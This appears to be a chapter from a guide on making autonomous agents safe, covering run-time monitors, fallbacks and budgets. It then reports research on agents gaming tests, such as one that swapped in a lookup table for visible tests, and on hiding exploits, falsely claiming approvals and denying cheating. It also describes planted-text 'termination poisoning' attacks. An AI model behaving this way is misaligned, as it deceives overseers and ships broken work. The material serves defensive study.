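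A series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends $24,000 to one account in five transfers of $4,800, each below the $5,000 limit that requires a second approval. A rule about the total would catch this, but only if the harness keeps a record of earlier transfers. Wu, Jia and colleagues argue that guards lose evidence that builds up across cycles if they reset at each one.

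### Checking a certificate as the run proceeds

If nobody has been able to verify a system's barrier certificate in advance, a monitor can check it near the states the system visits. This is much less work because a grid with 100 points per variable has a trillion points for a six-variable system, while a single path through it needs only about a hundred.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents such a monitor. It requires the equations of motion and limits on what the controller can do, such as a satellite's maximum thrust, but no information about how the controller makes its decisions.

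1. Observe the current state.
2. Calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time.
3. Check whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout that region.
4. If they fail anywhere in it, raise a warning and start a fail-safe response.

If the monitor observes the system every e seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds, the region has to cover the next 2e + h seconds, because one interval passes during the calculation and another before the next result. Each check must finish within e seconds.

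For example, suppose a server crashes when temporary files exceed 6 GB, and the running commands can write at most 0.1 GB per second. The monitor checks their size every 10 seconds, and stopping all writes takes 5 seconds. It must therefore plan for the next 25 seconds of writes. The commands could add 2.5 GB in that time, so the monitor has to intervene once the files exceed 3.5 GB.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. Full verification of one neural-network certificate had timed out after two hours. The run-time checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between control decisions. However, the guarantee requires every check to meet that deadline, which an average does not prove.

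With a certificate known to be faulty, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, though it might never have gone there. Even a correct warning may come too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe region.

### Handing over to a simple fallback

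A warning is useful only if something safe can take over. The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller with a simpler, verified backup that can override it. Henzinger and colleagues describe this architecture as widely used in control engineering.

1. Before the run, work out from which states the backup can keep the system safe.
2. At each step, predict whether the main controller's next action could take the system outside those states.
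3. If it could, give control to the backup before the action happens.
4. Return control only when the system is well inside the safe region again.

Suppose a drone's landing routine uses at most 8% of the battery, and each step of normal flight uses at most 1%. The landing routine must take over from the main controller before the battery falls below 9%. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the safety argument depends only on the landing routine, the battery reading and the switch between the two controllers.

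For the overnight agent, the fallback could be a short script that withdraws the agent's credentials, kills its processes and restores the last saved version of the repository. The team needs to test this script from awkward states, such as halfway through a change to the customer table. A second language model would make a poor fallback because both models may well misread the same instruction in the same way. Butler and Finelli likewise question whether separately written versions of a program fail independently.

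| Method | Definition of unsafe | Prediction | Time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | A rule that software can apply to an action | What the action will do | The action waits for the check |
| Run-time certificate check | A set of unsafe states and a certificate | Every state reachable in the time ahead | The time ahead covers two intervals plus the fail-safe |
| Simplex | The states from which the backup cannot keep the system safe | Whether the next action could lead to one of them | The backup takes over before that action |

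### From robots to language-model agents

These methods suit robots because engineers can often describe a robot's state with a few numbers. The satellite's state consists of three coordinates and three velocities, and its limited thrust keeps it from changing course instantly. But the overnight agent can empty a healthy database with one command in under a second, so a monitor that only watches the state will be too late.

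Many unsafe states also can't be defined by a formula. Ordinary code can detect an empty table, but it can't reliably detect an email that misleads a customer or an edit that weakens a login check. A language model can check for these, but it makes the errors described earlier. The engineer therefore has to rely less on prediction and more on limiting what any action can do.

A sandbox keeps the agent out of unsafe states by running it in an isolated environment. It could give the overnight agent a copy of the repository, an artificial database and access to a fixed set of packages, but no production credentials. The engineer can then define "unsafe" as any effect outside the sandbox, which is much easier to check than whether an action is harmful. The guarantee depends on the isolation having no flaws.

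The sandbox also does not protect against harmful code after it leaves the sandbox. If the agent deletes an input check and the team deploys the code in the morning, the damage happens outside the sandbox, hours after the run. The finished changes need their own security review, which should compare them with the original code, because many small losses of security are harder to notice when each review covers only the latest edit.

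### Actions that cannot be undone

If the agent must act on real systems, the engineer can make as many of its actions as possible reversible. The harness can save a snapshot before each change, mark records as deleted instead of erasing them, and hold outgoing emails until morning. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots or empty the holding queue. Someone has to try restoring a snapshot, because an untested backup may not work.

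Even a successful restore does not recover the orders customers tried to place while the database was empty. Some actions cannot be undone, such as paying a stranger or publishing a password on the internet.

Irreversible actions therefore need a person's approval. The harness should save the exact command, show the person what it will affect, and run exactly that command if the person approves. If the agent could edit a script after a person approved it, the approval would be worthless. Nobody is awake to answer the overnight agent, so the harness can queue the request and let the agent continue with other work. This is practical only if requests are rare, which is another reason to make most actions reversible.

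Some irreversible actions may be too frequent for individual approval. Wu, Jia and colleagues propose sending all of them through one gate and setting a budget B for those that break a recorded rule or accompany evidence of an attack. When the count reaches B, the run stops and the operator takes over. If each cycle can contain at most m irreversible actions, then

rule-breaking actions ≤ B + m − 1

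With B = 3 and m = 5, at most seven forbidden actions can occur, however long the run lasts. The four beyond B are possible because the count may lag behind the actions within a cycle. Where the harness can recognise a forbidden action before it runs, it is better to refuse it.

Some actions comply with every rule even though the operator would never have authorised them. Suppose each cycle allows at most m actions, and a checker detects such an action and stops the run with a probability of at least q in each cycle where one occurs. The expected number of these actions is then at most m/q, which is ten when m = 5 and q = 0.5. Unlike the rule-based bound, this one depends on a model's judgement, and nobody knows q for a kind of mistake that has not happened yet. Both bounds limit the number of actions but not the harm, since a single email can go to every customer.

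### A proposed viability index

Marín and Chaudhary propose reducing an agent's distance from its safety limits to one number, the viability index. For each limit they calculate

d = (limit − reading) / limit

so that d is 1 when the reading is zero, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. They use three such distances, each cut off at −1 and 1. The first measures how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from normal, the second how differently the system treats groups of people, and the third how unstable the monitoring has become. The index is a weighted average:

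VI = 0.5 d₁ + 0.3 d₂ + 0.2 d₃

A straight line fitted to the last 50 values then predicts when the index will reach zero. If VI is 0.6 and falls by 0.01 per operation, the forecast is 60 operations.

The average can hide a violation. If d₁ is −0.9 and the other two distances are 1, the index is still positive, at 0.05. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this and work through an example in which a loan system increasingly rejects applicants from a minority. After 300 applications, the index is 0.76 and the system is forecast to stay safe for another 1,219. But it violates the fairness limit after only 181 more, and the index is still 0.63 after 500 applications. They call the forecast conservative, but in this example it is dangerously late.

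Besides using the index, their system classifies the overall state by its worst distance, which would reveal the broken fairness limit. They suggest forecasting each distance separately as a possible improvement. In the five-transfer example, the index stays at about 0.91 throughout, and a separate rule about sequences blocks the last transfer.

Nobody has tested the proposal empirically yet. Marín and Chaudhary calculate both examples from assumed numbers and report no measured detection rates or false alarms. An engineer who wants to try the idea on the overnight agent could start by logging each distance separately and acting on the smallest. The engineer would still need a way to measure each distance, and nobody has a reliable one for a weakened login check.

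## When the meter is gamed or attacked

A loop that keeps whatever scores well will accumulate results that the meter scored too high. An agent may also manipulate the reading instead of doing the task, and an outsider may plant text that misleads the agent about whether it has finished. The forecasts and alarms described earlier don't account for these problems, because they assume that the meter's errors are random and unrelated to what the loop does next.

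### Retrying until the meter accepts

Even an honest agent can get wrong work accepted if it retries until a judge approves. Suppose each attempt at a hard bug has a 2% chance of being correct, and a judge accepts 90% of correct fixes and 5% of wrong ones. A single attempt ends in a wrong acceptance about 5% of the time. If the loop retries until the judge accepts, up to 50 times, 71% of runs end in a wrong acceptance and 26% in a right one. In both cases 73% of acceptances are wrong, but with retries almost every run ends in an acceptance. If the bug cannot be fixed, the judge still accepts something in 92% of runs.

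Keeping the best-scoring attempt has a similar effect. A score consists of the true quality plus an error, so the highest score tends to go to an attempt with an unusually favourable error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a "gold-standard" reward model, a model that scores text, stand in for human judges. Other reward models learned from its labels and then selected the answers. When one of these picks the best of n answers, the true quality follows

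R = d(α − βd), where d = √K and K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

R is the gain over a single answer, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. K is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the output from what the model would normally write. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the formula gives the following.

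| Attempts | d | True gain over one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.40 |

The winning score keeps rising down the table, so the meter doesn't show where the peak is. Stopping too early loses little here, because ten attempts achieve 92% of the best possible gain.

For reinforcement learning, which trains a model to score well instead of selecting among its answers, the formula is R = d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

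More data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a meter trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. These comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in their simplified model they contain no information about any others. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

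gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to the question at hand. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is 37% more for 500 times the data. Selecting harder than the data can support gains nothing and risks overoptimisation, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow only in step with ln(pM).

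In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores and much smaller models learned from its comparisons. With clean labels, the predicted dependence on M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its flatness.

A loop can also overfit a judge through feedback alone. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise essays in response to a judge model's comments and scores. The judge's scores rose while human ratings of the essays' quality stalled or fell.

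### Visible and hidden tests

The overnight agent's meter is a set of tests that it can read. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such a meter can depart from the real goal. It gave coding agents 30 systems to build from scratch, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The written specification required everything the hidden tests checked.

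The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the project. For the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in lines of code. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide to the gap.

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler, and a search program kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version recognised the visible test programs and looked up their outputs in a table. The search program chose this version because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

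Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores is a poor measure of dishonesty, since an honest but weak programmer would also find it harder to make features work together. Either way, the number of visible tests passed overstates how much of the system works.

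Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that is capable of the task but lacks feedback.

### Training that favours the grader

A model that pursues the intended goal behaves the same as one that pursues the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

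Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The more closely a copy's behaviour followed the preference its documents gave the grader, the more the model was seeking reward.

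The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. These versions had no safety training, so the results may overstate the problem in released models. Sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 other coding evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied.

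Training a model to cheat on tests also strengthened this tendency, raising the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model.

These results make good behaviour under a meter harder to interpret. The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty was to its advantage, so an audit under those conditions would have found little wrong.

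### How often agents cheat

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

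Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with a score, crossing boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

A low rate in one test does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. The overnight agent's instruction to make every test pass is uncomfortably similar.

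Cheating also spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When agents saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

This matters for loops that use sub-agents or save notes between sessions. A handoff should list failed fixes, as recommended earlier, but it is safer to leave out the text of any cheat.

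Asking an agent whether it cheated may not produce a truthful answer. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### What access does to the evidence

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a change is good by *c*/*a*, where *c* is the meter's acceptance rate for good changes and *a* is its acceptance rate for bad ones. If *c* is 90% and *a* is 5%, the factor is 18. Access to the meter raises *a*, often without visibly changing the readings.

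- If the agent can read the meter, it can fit its work to the cases that the meter checks. If a rises to 30%, the factor falls to 3.
- If the agent can write to the meter, for instance by editing a test, it can make bad work pass as easily as good work. The factor is then close to 1, so an acceptance means almost nothing.
- If developers trained the agent on the meter, or on one like it, the agent may have learned what satisfies it without ever seeing its code. Nobody can read the new value of a off a list of file permissions, so someone has to measure it with this agent.

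An audit of a meter with one agent is therefore weak evidence of its reliability with another. The judge errors measured earlier occurred when nothing was trying to fool the judge, so they represent the best case.

### Text that keeps an agent working

An agent usually decides for itself when to stop, using its message history, which contains web pages, documents and error messages that other people wrote. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies "termination poisoning", in which an attacker puts text where the agent will read it, so that the agent treats a finished task as unfinished. The attacker cannot see or change the agent's instructions, memory or code.

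The study tested eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions that require several steps and tools. It used ten kinds of misleading text, adapted each to every task, and ran each combination five times, for 3,000 runs per model. It then divided the number of steps taken with the planted text by the number taken without it. The tools were simulated, so broken websites could not distort the counts, but the study did not test how often such text would reach an agent on the real web.

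The fixed texts multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini, and a few combinations slightly shortened the run. An automated version, which first probed each model for weaknesses and then wrote its own text, multiplied the steps by 3.57 on average and by 25 at most.

Open-ended tasks were generally more vulnerable than those with a checkable answer, because nothing in an open-ended task shows when it is complete. One kind of text multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics, where the agent can verify that it has finished. However, another kind of text had relatively little effect on science questions, which the researchers class as open-ended.

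A hard cap limits the damage but may not reveal it. If the overnight agent normally takes 80 cycles, a 3.57-fold increase brings the run to 286, still well below its cap of 500. The engineer would see an expensive run that ended normally. With a 25-fold increase, the cap would stop the run at cycle 500 instead of 2,000. A simple remedy for this agent is to have the harness run the tests and end the loop when they pass, regardless of the agent's own assessment of its progress.

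### A false "done"

The opposite error is stopping too early. Planted text could in principle cause this by convincing the agent that someone else has already done or approved the work. The agent can also cause it without an attack, by falsely reporting success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. A team that runs one session a night could expect about seven such cases a year, if its sessions resemble those in the study.

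A false "not done" wastes at most the rest of the budget, but the budget doesn't limit the harm from a false "done", which begins when someone deploys the work. The harness should therefore take an approval directly from the reviewing process and ignore any approval reported in the history.

### Budgets and completion checks outside the agent

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a harness that does not let the agent decide how much to spend or when a task is complete.

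1. Before the run, trusted software divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new ones.
2. Each subtask gets one token allowance, based on past runs without attacks. Retries, restarts and new names do not renew it.
3. Every model call and tool call goes through a gateway, which reserves the maximum cost of a model call before sending it.
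4. A subtask counts as complete only when the trusted software finds the right result in the outside system, such as an order record. The agent cannot see the condition, and the word "completed" in a tool's output has no effect.
5. An interrupted subtask can draw on a shared recovery budget, which nothing refills.

They tested the harness on simulated customer service and similar tasks, with three attacks that inflate token use. The table shows the results for a Qwen model at the strongest setting of each attack.

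| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Tokens with it | Saving | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool outputs | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| Repeated padding of the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | +5 points |

A strict budget can reduce success, as in the padding attack, where the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. But across all settings, the recovery budget raised the success rate under attack from 21–31% to 55–64%. When there was no attack, the defence made almost no difference to success or token use.

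The defense saved little against false errors, partly because the attack was weak, with at most four errors per task. The undefended agent had a step limit and a deadline but no token budget, so the study does not show how much a plain token cap would have saved.

The guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the trusted software or the gateway. Software must also be able to check whether each subtask is complete, as it could for "make test 23 pass" but not for "make the date handling robust." If the completion condition is wrong, the harness will still enforce it.

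### Keeping the meter away from the agent and its reading

A judge that reads the message history also reads any text an attacker has planted there. A meter that takes only numbers from trusted software, such as a count of database rows, is not exposed to planted text. But it can't assess anything that requires reading, such as whether an error message makes sense to a customer. An attacker can also still change what it counts, for example by creating fake signups.

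The meter should also run where the agent has no access, as Park and Choi's isolated evaluator did. For the overnight agent, the harness can copy the repository to a clean machine after each cycle, restore the original test files and run them there. This takes extra time, and someone has to maintain a second environment. Running the tests there stops the agent from editing the meter, but the code under test still runs on that machine, so a program that looks up the expected outputs will still pass.

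### Hidden checks and minimal feedback

Hidden tests can catch such a program. In the earlier example with up to 50 retries, 73% of the accepted fixes were wrong. A hidden check that examines each accepted fix once would cut that to 13%, if it has the same error rates as the judge and its errors are independent of the judge's. It would also reject 10% of the correct fixes.

A hidden check becomes less useful each time the agent sees a result. Suppose the check compares 40 yes-or-no answers with the correct ones. An agent that changes one answer at a time, and learns only whether the score rose, can work out all 40 in about 40 submissions. If it learns only whether every answer is correct, each failed submission rules out just one of about a trillion combinations.

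Sign-only feedback, which did little harm to the performance of Park and Choi's agent, therefore still reveals a lot over a long run. It is safer to give the agent feedback from the visible tests and save the hidden ones for a final verdict, although an honest agent then cannot fix faults that only the hidden tests catch. If the team sends the work back after a hidden failure, it should write new hidden tests before the next verdict.

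NIST, the US standards agency, describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves an evaluation task with information the designers did not mean it to have. NIST validated the cases it reports by human review but warns that its detection tool may have missed others. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. A checking machine should therefore be able to send back only the verdict.

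A team can also plant a shortcut and watch for its use. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to realistic coding and terminal tasks, so software can identify cheating without a human reviewer or judge model. The engineer could leave a file that appears to contain the expected test outputs and log every attempt to open it. This detects only use of the planted shortcut, and an agent may recognise the trap. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models identified a stated grader preference as a test and chose the answer that would look better.

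### Combining unlike meters

If two meters each accept 5% of bad changes and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of bad changes will pass both. If they make the same mistakes, 5% will still pass. With two copies of one judge model, or two judges that read the same history, the rate is likely to be much closer to 5%. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that groups of reward models reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it.

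Meters that observe different things are less likely to fail together. For the overnight agent, these could be hidden tests, a security analyser, and a judge that sees only the code changes. A lookup table might pass hidden tests that resemble the visible ones, but the judge would probably flag a file full of expected outputs.

Every additional meter also rejects some good work. If three meters each accept 90% of good changes and their errors are independent, only 73% of good changes pass all three. If the loop retries until all three accept, it again selects for mistakes, this time the ones all three meters share.
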